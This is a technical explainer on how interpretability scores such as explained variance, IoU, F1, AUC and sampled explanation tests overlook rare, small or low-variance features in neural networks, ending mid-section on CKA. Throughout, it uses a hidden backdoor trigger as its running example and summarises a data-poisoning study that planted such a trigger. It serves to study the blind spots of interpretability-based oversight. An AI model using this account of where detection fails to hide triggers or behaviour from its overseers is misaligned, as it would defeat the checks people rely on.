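# How interpretability metrics miss small, rare and low-variance features

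## What makes a feature small, rare or low in footprint

Interpretability research tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Engineers design a network's training procedure but do not choose what the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

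Researchers judge interpretability tools by scores, such as how much of a network's internal activity a tool reproduces or how often a detector is right. Many of these scores are averages over a large sample of text or images, so a feature that appears in very few examples, or that changes the network's internal activity only slightly, hardly affects them. The feature may still matter a great deal. For example, a network could carry an internal signal that appears once in a million words and switches on harmful behaviour, and a tool could miss it and still score almost perfectly.

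### Activations, features and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activations. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 entries, so each list is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a text being in French or a photograph containing a dog's snout. In the usual picture, each feature has a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this picture in detail. If two features with directions d₁ and d₂ are present with strengths c₁ and c₂, the activations are the sum c₁d₁ + c₂d₂. A feature fires, or is active, when its strength is not zero.

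A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent many more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature fires, those that overlap with it seem to fire a little too. Interference is low if features are sparse (each is absent from most inputs), because two overlapping features then seldom fire together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and spread their directions out like the corners of a pentagon.

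Some features may therefore never enter the network. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a regime of partial representation, in which some features have no direction even though the directions of others already overlap. A tool's failure to find a feature is a problem only if the network represents that feature.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Superposition makes single neurons a poor place to look for features, because one neuron takes part in many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a *latent*, has its own direction. The encoder computes a strength for every latent and sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its latent's direction and adds the results. Training minimizes the squared difference between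 the original and rebuilt activations, while a penalty or a fixed quota limits how many latents are active at once.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations and studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents closely. One of these latents fired mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. The closest matching neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. Anyone inspecting the model neuron by neuron would have concluded that it had no representation of Arabic script.

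To build a *probe*, the researcher instead starts with a named property, collects labelled examples, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. Barez and colleagues date the method's peak to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to test whether activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore places probe results near the bottom of its scale of claims about features. Claims near the top require an experimenter to change the feature and measure the effect on behaviour.

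### Small, rare and low-variance features

Three properties can make a feature easy to overlook, and they are easy to confuse.

A feature is *small* if it takes up few pixels of an image or few tokens of a text, and *rare* if few inputs contain it. A full stop is small but extremely common, while Arabic script in a mostly English collection is rare but can fill a whole document. A feature's *firing frequency* is the share of inputs or tokens on which it is active. If every document has a thousand tokens and a feature is active on one token in each, its firing frequency is 100% by document and 0.1% by token.

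A feature is *low-variance* if it moves the activations only slightly around their average. This can happen because the feature fires rarely or weakly. It can also happen because the feature is small, if activations are averaged over positions. For example, averaging over a 14-by-14 grid of image patches reduces a feature present in one patch to 1/196 of its strength. A feature's *footprint* is how much it shows up in averages over data, which depends on how often and how strongly it fires.

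Being small, rare or low in footprint doesn't imply that a feature has a small effect on behaviour. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, which appeared to be the latent's function. Much rarer causes can also have drastic effects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger phrase in 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the training tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. The trained model produced gibberish after the phrase.

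A direction's variance is also an unreliable guide to its effect on a model's output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small but contribute almost nothing to its predictions. Quemy then moved the activations equal distances along different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next token changed. Eight directions chosen for their effect on the output changed the predictions by an average of 6.0 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), compared with 0.56 for eight random directions and 0.12 for the eight with the most variance. Most of the dimensions the model needed were for rare words. The median token in the most frequent quarter survived compression to 8 dimensions nearly intact, while the median token in the rarest quarter needed more than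 128. GPT-2 is an extreme case, though. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models Quemy tested, the directions with the most variance were roughly the same as those with the most effect.

Anthropic's 2026 report *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar case in larger models. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the researchers split the activations for a concept into a part built from a few directions tied to the words the model is disposed to produce, and a remainder. The first part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Shi and colleagues note that the models are proprietary and that they know of no replication, so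 the exact percentages deserve some caution.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives the importance of a direction as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the activations move along it. The paper also reports that sensitivity, averaged over tokens, is about the same in all 768 dimensions of GPT-2. Taken literally, that would make importance follow variance, but Quemy's steering results suggest that some directions are far more sensitive than most. The formula can still rate a feature that fires often but weakly as important, since high sensitivity makes up for low variance. It underrates a feature that fires once in a million tokens, because such a feature barely affects the variance or the average sensitivity, however strongly it acts when it fires.

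### The variance a feature contributes

A short calculation shows how much. Take a feature with firing frequency p that always has the same strength m when it fires. Its strength is m with probability p and zero otherwise, so its mean is pm and the mean of its square is pm². The variance is the second quantity minus the square of the first:

variance = pm² − (pm)² = p(1 − p)m²

For a rare feature, 1 − p is close to 1, so the variance p(1 − p)m² is approximately pm². Halving the frequency halves the variance, and halving the strength cuts it to a quarter. The variance is also close to zero for a feature that is nearly always on, because 1 − p approaches zero. Real features vary in strength. If the strength has a variance of s² around m, this adds ps² to the feature's variance, which is again proportional to p.

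Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features whose directions are at right angles, each firing with probability p = 0.02 and strength m = 1. Each contributes a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, for a total of 19.6. The network also has a trigger feature, which switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. This feature has the same strength, m = 1, but fires on one input in a million.

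| Feature | Firing frequency p | Strength m | Variance | Share of 19.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary feature | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0196 | 0.1% |
| An equally frequent but weak feature | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.000196 | 0.001% |
| The trigger feature | 0.000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000005% |

The trigger accounts for about 5 parts in 100 million of the variance. The usual score for an SAE's reconstructions is *explained variance*, which *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines as one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance of the activations. An SAE that rebuilt all the ordinary features perfectly but had no latent for the trigger would score 0.99999995. Dropping one ordinary feature would lower the score by 0.001, nearly 20,000 times as much as missing the trigger. To count as much as one ordinary feature, the trigger would have to fire 140 times as strongly.

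When the trigger fires, however, it makes up about 5% of the squared length of the activations, because about 20 ordinary features are active alongside it. Its share becomes tiny only when the average includes the other 999,999 inputs. A test set of 100,000 inputs has roughly a 10% chance of containing the trigger. If it doesn't, an SAE with a latent for the trigger would get exactly the same score as an otherwise identical SAE without one.

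### The loss a rare error adds

Explained variance doesn't measure how the network uses its activations. Researchers therefore also replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A common score, *loss recovered*, compares the average loss with the reconstruction in place to the average loss with the activations blanked out.

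Such a score is an improvement for weak features with strong effects, since it measures the effect directly, but it does little for rare ones. Suppose that, without the trigger feature, the model's loss rises by 5 nats on the one token in a million where the feature should have fired. This is a severe error, as the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 148, but the average loss rises by only 5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 nats. The intact GPT-2 small in Quemy's experiments had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 29.3, which the extra error would raise to about 29.3001. The average also weights every token equally, so an increase of 5 nats on the first word of a destructive command has the same effect on the score as one on a misspelt surname.

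### Four ways of losing a rare feature

Even when a network represents a feature, an interpretability analysis can miss it at several points, from training the tool to reading its score.

A feature is *not learned* if the tool never acquires anything that corresponds to it. An SAE is trained to reduce the same squared error that explained variance reports, so a feature that barely affects the score also has little effect on training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average training signal for an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature fires. In the example above, the same error in a latent's direction would produce a correction 20,000 times smaller for the trigger than for an ordinary feature. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which many SAEs use, reduce this disadvantage but don't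 remove it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers working with bird photographs looked for a latent for purple underparts, and none of the four images they retrieved showed any. The paper attributes the failure to the rarity of such birds in the data, but purple underparts also fill only a small part of the picture, and one example cannot separate the two causes.

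A feature is *excluded* if a rule removes it before scoring. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built synthetic activations from 16,384 known features and trained probes on the 4,096 most frequent. The probes' mean F1, a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, was 0.974, but this score does not cover the other 12,288 features.

A feature goes *unnoticed* if the tool lacks it and the score hardly changes. For example, missing the trigger lowers an SAE's explained variance by only 0.00000005.

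A feature is *underscored* if the tool has found it but its score is still low. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent is an example. Only 81% of the tokens it fired on were in Arabic script, because Arabic is so rare in the data that firing on about 3 in 10,000 of the other tokens is enough to lower the figure that far. Where the latent fired strongly, 98% of the tokens were Arabic.

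## Overlap and accuracy scores for describing single units

Researchers can interpret a network by describing one *unit* at a time, such as a neuron or an SAE latent. They look for a concept that is present when the unit is active and absent when it is not, then score how well the concept matches the unit's activity. An early score of this kind, from work on image networks, already has most of the properties that make rare concepts hard to find.

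### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) described the units of convolutional networks, then the standard kind of image network. Each unit produces a coarse map of its activation across the image. The researchers compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images labelled for scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

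For each unit, they first found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images. They then enlarged each activation map to the size of its image and marked the pixels where the activation reached the threshold. Finally, they divided the number of pixels that had both the mark and the concept's label by the number that had at least one of the two. This ratio is the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is 1 if the marked and labeled pixels match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. Because they added up the pixels over the whole data set before dividing, large and frequent examples of a concept weigh more than small and scarce ones.

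A unit counted as a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept was above 0.04. If several concepts passed, the unit's label was the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

Bau and colleagues used this count to show that single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. When they randomly rotated a layer's activations, which mixes the units but preserves all the information, 80% of the concepts lost their detectors. Changing the IoU cut-off altered the number of detectors but kept the ranking of networks stable, so the exact value hardly matters for comparing networks, though it matters much more for checking whether a network has a unit for a particular rare concept.

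### A ceiling on IoU

Suppose the marked pixels make up a share q of all pixels and the labelled pixels a share p. The intersection cannot be larger than the smaller share, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

Network Dissection fixes q, the share of pixels that a unit's mark covers, at 0.005. If a concept covers a smaller share p, the highest possible overlap score is p/0.005. This falls to 0.04, the threshold for counting a unit as a detector, when p is 0.0002, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can never have a detector, however well a unit responds to it. For example, a concept that fills 1% of the picture in one image out of a hundred covers 0.01% of the pixels, and its score can't exceed 0.02. The unit's mark still has to cover 0.5% of the pixels, so at least 98% of the mark falls outside the concept, even if the unit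 responds far more weakly there. The threshold also rules out concepts that cover more than 12.5% of the pixels.

The figure of 0.02% is approximate, because the threshold and the IoU use different sets of images. Bau and colleagues set the threshold on the whole collection, but many of its images have no labels of a given category. They therefore calculated the IoU for a part such as "wheel" only on images with at least one labelled part, and both p and q refer to the pixels of those images. A unit that responds strongly to parts may exceed its threshold on 1% of those pixels, which halves the ceiling. The ceiling is higher for a unit that responds to parts less than average.

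The ceiling also limits the scores of concepts that do pass, such as scenes. Broden has 468 scene classes with an average of 38 images each, or about 17,800 images if every image has one scene label. Bau and colleagues excluded labels with fewer than ten images, so the rarest remaining scene makes up about 0.06% of the images. A perfect detector for it would get an IoU of 0.11, compared with 0.43 for a scene of average frequency, so the rarest scenes are underscored in the sense used in the previous section.

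Slight errors of position also lower IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a mark matches a square object n pixels wide but is shifted one pixel to the side, the IoU is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for a 5×5 square and 0.96 for a 50×50 square. A three-pixel shift gives 0.25 and 0.89. Errors of this size are to be expected when a mark comes from a much coarser map.

### Testing the scores themselves

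IoU is one of many scores in use. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) expresses 19 earlier evaluation methods in a common form and compares 18 scores. Each score takes two lists, one with the unit's activation on each input and one recording whether the concept is present in that input.

The researchers then altered the concept's labels and checked whether the score fell. In the *missing-labels test*, they deleted half of the labels at random, as if the description were too narrow ("black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats). In the *extra-labels test*, they doubled the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, as if the description were too broad ("animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs). A useful score should fall in both cases. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every test. They ran the tests on real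 units from image and language models, and on simulated units that fire exactly when their concept is present.

Oikarinen and colleagues use names for two of the scores that are easy to misread. *Precision* normally means the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and *recall* the share of real cases it detects. They treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it, which swaps the two. Their recall is the share of the unit's firings on which the concept is present, which is the unit's precision as a detector. The table names the scores with the unit as the detector and gives the results for real units.

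| Score | Units whose score fell with half the labels | Units whose score fell with twice the labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (the paper's "recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Recall (the paper's "precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC, with the unit's activity as the truth | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| AUC, with the concept as the truth | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
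| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

*Accuracy* is the share of all inputs on which unit and concept agree. *AUC* is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.

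A common way to check a description is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits. Bau and colleagues did this with 15 image patches per unit. This check measures only precision, so "animal" does as well as "dog" for a unit that responds to dogs.

### Why rarity makes scores fail

Oikarinen and colleagues found that the scores failed mainly because they handle rare concepts badly. When a concept was present in more than 10% of the inputs, only precision failed the extra-labels test on simulated units.

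If a unit fires on exactly the 1,000 inputs out of a million that contain its concept, its firing frequency is 0.001. The extra-labels test adds 1,000 wrong labels. Half the labels are now wrong, but unit and label still agree on 999,000 inputs, so accuracy is 0.999. For the AUC, with the unit's activity as the truth, all 1,000 positive cases have a label, and so do 1,000 of the 999,000 negative cases. A random positive case ties with a random negative one in about one in a thousand comparisons and ranks higher in the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.9995. The IoU is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1,000/(1,000 + 2,000) = 0.67.

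The same calculation for other frequencies shows the pattern:

| Firing frequency | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.99995 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and AUC count the inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. If the concept is rare, these are nearly all the inputs, so even about as many errors as there are real cases barely change either score. F1 and IoU leave these inputs out. In the paper's simulations, AUC fell by 0.0008 at a concept frequency of 0.1%, somewhat more than the 0.0005 given by the paper's formula, but both drops are too small to pass the test.

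Taking the concept as the truth, as researchers usually do when they calculate the AUC of a trained probe, doesn't solve the problem. The AUC then falls when a description is too broad but hardly changes when it is too narrow. If the unit fires on 1,000 inputs and only 500 of them contain the concept, half of its activations are false positives, but the AUC is still 0.9997.

Random label changes may not reflect the more systematic errors in real descriptions, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet. They replaced each concept with its next broader category or its largest subcategory, and found much the same pattern of passes and failures. They also used units with a known function, such as the output units of image classifiers, and measured how reliably each score ranked the right description above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with an average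 of 0.88 out of 1. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, accuracy 0.72, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. Cosine similarity did almost as well as correlation, but its performance dropped sharply when they added a constant to every activation, which doesn't change what a unit responds to.

### How IoU passes and still loses rare concepts

IoU passes both tests, but Network Dissection used it and could not find a detector for any concept below 0.02%. The results differ because of the threshold. The simulated units in the tests were either on or off and fired exactly as often as their concept occurred, so p and q were always equal and the ceiling was always 1. For the real units, Oikarinen and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on a validation set, and they noted that it is hard to find one that suits all neurons.

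With a fixed threshold, even IoU can fail the extra-labels test. Suppose a concept covers 0.01% of the inputs and a unit ranks all of them first, but the unit counts as active on its top 0.5%. The IoU is 0.02. Doubling the number of labels by adding random ones adds about 0.01% of the inputs to the union and almost nothing to the intersection. The IoU falls from 0.0200 to 0.0197, a drop of 0.0003, when the test requires 0.001. The drop is small because the unit's active set is 50 times as large as the concept, so the extra labels barely enlarge the union.

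Letting the threshold vary removes the ceiling, but rare concepts still tend to score low because of false alarms. Suppose a unit fires on every input that contains its concept and on 0.01% of all other inputs. If the concept is present in 10% of a million inputs, the unit fires correctly 100,000 times and falsely 90 times, for an IoU of 0.999. If the concept is present in only 10 of the million, the same false alarm rate produces 100 false alarms, and the IoU is 10/110 = 0.09.

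Whether the low score is a mistake depends on what the score is for. The concept describes the unit poorly, because it accounts for only one in eleven of the unit's firings. But the unit is still very useful as a detector, since it narrows a million inputs down to 110 and catches all ten real cases. IoU combines both properties in one number, so anyone looking for rare features needs to check precision and recall separately, along with the number of real cases behind them.

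### Explanations tested on a sample

Language models have no equivalent of Broden's labelled pixels, so researchers have automated the labelling. In a procedure that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, one language model reads excerpts on which a unit fires strongly and writes an explanation. A second model uses the explanation to predict the unit's activation on new excerpts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Running the second model on a whole corpus would take a lot of compute, so researchers use a sample of excerpts, and the score depends on which ones they choose.

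A small uniform random sample is a poor test of explanations for rare features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of all tokens. A small random sample will probably contain neither, in which case it cannot test any explanation of the latent.

The usual solution is *top-and-random sampling*, which takes about half of the excerpts from the unit's strongest activations and the rest at random. This guarantees positive cases but rarely tests whether the explanation is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. If the concept is present in 1% of inputs and the explanation wrongly covers another 1%, the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs is wrongly covered is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%. If both percentages are 0.1%,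 the chance is 2.5%. In the paper's simulations, the overly broad explanation scored lower than the correct one in 22.6% and 2.7% of runs. In the other runs it scored as well, although it covered twice as many inputs.

Current benchmarks still sample in a similar way. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. The judging model receives 14 windows of 21 tokens each: two from the latent's strongest activations, two drawn in proportion to activation, and ten at random. If an explanation wrongly covers one token in 10,000, the 210 tokens in the random windows have about a 2% chance of including such a token.

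One remedy is to sample informative inputs more often and give each a correspondingly smaller weight. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with human raters and image networks. It used an image-and-text model, SigLIP, to estimate which images contained the concept before people labelled them, and chose mainly images where both this estimate and the unit's activation were high. Every image had some chance of selection, so the weights could correct for the uneven sampling. The method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same error. Using the unit's activation alone, without SigLIP, worked less well but still much better than uniform sampling. However, the sample will seldom include occurrences of the concept that SigLIP misses and that don't activate the unit, and these are the cases that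 would reveal low recall.

Their study also shows how rater errors affect rare concepts. The raters, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, were wrong on about 13% of the images. If a concept is present in 10 images out of 1,000, they will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others as containing it, so more than nine tenths of the positive labels are false. The researchers therefore combined several ratings by Bayes' rule, starting from an assumed frequency of 1%. A single "yes" then raises the probability that the concept is present to only 6%, and three out of three raise it to 75%. This reduced the number of ratings by a further factor of about five and brought the cost of the study down from an estimated $108,000 to $720. But these probabilities depend heavily on the assumed frequency. If the true frequency is 0.01%, three "yes" votes mean a probability of only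 3%.

No sampling method helps if the text contains no examples of a feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which examines how much the choices in this procedure affect the scores, notes that the corpus determines which features can be scored. Features that never fire in it are excluded from the average.

### Averaging over latents

An explanation score applies to one latent, but SAE developers usually want a score for the whole dictionary. They tend to average the scores of randomly chosen latents, which gives a rare latent the same weight as a common one. Few other scores in this field weight them equally, and some researchers think doing so gives rare latents too much weight.

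Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind that such an average can hide uninterpretable latents that fire often. They imagine an SAE for activations with N dimensions. N of its latents copy the activations and fire all the time. The others, which are far more numerous, each respond to one specific pair of words. The average score would be excellent, although the latents that do nearly all the reconstruction would be unintelligible. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires. This weighted average is closer to what someone would find by picking an ordinary prompt and looking at the active latents.

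A hypothetical SAE illustrates how far the two averages can diverge. It has 9,900 rare latents, each firing on one token in 100,000, and 100 common ones, each firing on 20% of tokens. Latents that people can interpret score 0.9, and the others score 0.1.

| Which latents are interpretable | Plain average | Frequency-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 9,900 rare ones | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Only the 100 common ones | 0.11 | 0.90 |

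The first row shows the case that worries Smith and colleagues. The second row matters for rare features, because the weighted average is 0.90 even though 99% of the latents are unintelligible. A single rare latent has a weight of about 5 in 10 million, so a latent for a dangerous trigger could have a meaningless explanation without visibly changing the weighted average. Smith and colleagues advise showing both averages, although they mainly discuss the weighted one.

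Evidence suggests that the worry about common latents is justified. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and measured each latent's *dominance*, its average share of the total activation on an input. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. The dominant latents were systematically harder to interpret and more often duplicated one another. Zhang and Wang therefore want evaluations to give dominant latents more weight, since misreading one distorts a large part of any explanation that uses it.

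*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports something similar for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Almost none of the latents that fired most often had a clear interpretation. The researchers had first compared stable and unstable latents matched for frequency and found no difference, because all of them came from this uninterpretable group. They then sampled 50 latents from each of three frequency bands. Reporting results by band is probably the best solution in general, because an average over all latents can hide a problem at one end of the range. However, their bands covered only the 20th to the 60th percentile of firing frequency, which left out the rarest fifth of the latents.

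### Does the feature fire whenever the concept is present?

Most descriptions of latents start from examples on which the latent fires. These examples provide good evidence of precision but little evidence of recall, which is often called *sensitivity* in work on SAEs. Recall may matter more for safety, because a latent that fires only on harmful requests is a poor detector if it misses most of them.

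To measure a latent's sensitivity, researchers must choose examples of the concept without reference to the latent. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 text snippets, about 20 million tokens in all, for their relevance to four concepts. Earlier work at Anthropic had identified a latent for each concept in a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The snippets contained too little text about one of the concepts, the Golden Gate Bridge, to measure its latent's sensitivity.

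Sensitivity takes much more data to estimate when a concept is rare. About 100 positive examples are enough to estimate it to within roughly 10 percentage points. If a concept appears in one snippet out of 100,000, a researcher would expect to find one or two examples among 160,000 snippets and would have to rate 10 million to find 100.

The other three concepts were brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Their latents mostly did not fire on snippets about the concept, even highly relevant ones. The brain-science latent did not fire anywhere in a passage on how nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, and the tourism latent did not fire anywhere in one on Angkor Wat. The SAE may still have represented these concepts, because a latent may stand for something narrower than its name and other latents may cover the rest. Another latent fired on every snippet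 rated at least 9 out of 10 for tourist attractions. For the other two concepts, even the most sensitive latent missed some snippets.

Generating new text can make up for a shortage of examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 excerpts on which a latent fired, had a language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent. They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among 1,347 latents with high explanation scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation probably doesn't explain these failures, because in a blind test people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

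The method still needs those first 15 excerpts. Tian and colleagues searched 2 million tokens and dropped any latent with fewer, which excludes latents that fire on less than about 7.5 tokens per million. They also dropped latents that stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened. Together, the rules removed 51% to 79% of the latents in the Gemma dictionaries, with the largest losses in the widest ones. Among the remaining latents, sensitivity was almost uncorrelated with firing frequency (−0.06). This is mildly reassuring about moderately rare latents, but the rarest had already been excluded.

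### Rare attributes of birds

If a dataset already has concept labels, researchers can look for a latent that matches each concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does this for two photograph datasets. CUB contains birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and the colour of each body part, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained SAEs on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using one activation vector per image. For each concept, they searched for the latent whose firing had the highest F1, or for a group of up to three latents that together scored higher.

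The failed search for purple underparts in the previous section comes from this study. The search still assigned the attribute a group of latents, because it always returns its best candidate, however poor. The SAE had 256 latents, with 32 active on each picture, so the average latent fired on 12.5% of pictures. If an attribute is present in 0.1% of pictures, a latent that fires this often can have an F1 of at most 2 × 0.001/(0.125 + 0.001), or 0.016, even if it catches every case. With 4,096 latents and still 32 active per picture, the average latent fires on 0.8% of pictures and the maximum F1 rises to 0.23. Some latents fire much less often than the average, so a better match is possible, but a small dictionary with a fixed number of active latents makes it hard to match rare attributes. Network Dissection's fixed threshold has a similar effect.

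Small features led to a different kind of error, in which the SAE picked up something large and common that tends to accompany the small detail. The latents matched to orange upperparts activated on orange birds, but in three of the four pictures the orange was on the underside. The latent matched to "sports ball" activated on tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Labeling errors also confuse the results, because some birds with plainly striped breasts weren't labeled as having them.

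The study's overall score is the average F1 over all attributes, so a rare attribute counts as much as a common one, but a complete failure on one of the 312 attributes lowers the average by at most 0.003. Probes trained on the original activations scored well above the SAEs on average, so the image models held more information about the attributes than individual latents captured. These averages do not show whether this is also true of purple underparts, or whether the image model never represented them.

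Larger dictionaries did not always produce better latents, even when their F1 scores rose. The researchers edited photographs to change a single attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and checked whether the latents matched to that attribute switched on or off accordingly. For one common type of SAE trained on the CLIP activations of the bird photographs, F1 minus the score of an untrained SAE of the same size kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edited photographs peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. This check covered only 43 bird attributes, chosen from the most frequent ones for each part of the body so that the researchers had clear examples to guide the editing.

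## Comparing representations by variance

Researchers also study whole layers at once, to summarise what a layer contains or to compare it with another network's layer or with brain recordings. Three common methods are principal component analysis (PCA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). These methods don't require concept labels, so researchers don't have to guess in advance what the layer represents. However, all three give more weight to features with higher variance.

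### How the three methods work

PCA starts from a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the researcher finds the direction along which the inputs vary most, which is the first *principal component*. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researcher keeps the first few components and drops the rest. If a layer's features are independent and their directions are at right angles, the components are the features, sorted by variance.

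Even a strict variance cut-off can drop many directions. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 727 neurons from monkey prefrontal cortex. To save computing time, they kept only the first 448 components, which held 99% of the variance. The discarded 1% was spread over as many as 279 directions.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems represent the same inputs. In each system, the researcher measures how different the activations are for every pair of inputs, for example by their Euclidean distance. The RSA score is the correlation between the two resulting tables of distances. The method is popular for comparing networks with brains because, as *Representational geometry* explains, researchers don't have to work out which unit corresponds to which neuron.

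If feature directions are at right angles, the squared distance between two inputs is the sum of the squared differences in each feature's strength. On average over random pairs of inputs, each feature contributes twice its variance, so a feature with 1% of the total variance makes up 1% of the average squared distance. Rarity also matters, because RSA studies often use few inputs. Among 100 inputs, a feature present in only one affects 99 of the 4,950 pairwise distances, or 2%.

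*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. For each network, CKA builds a table of the inner products between pairs of inputs' centred activations, instead of distances. The score is the cosine similarity of the two networks' tables and runs from 0 to 1. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) showed that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a similar centring step.

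Kornblith and colleagues also wrote CKA in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

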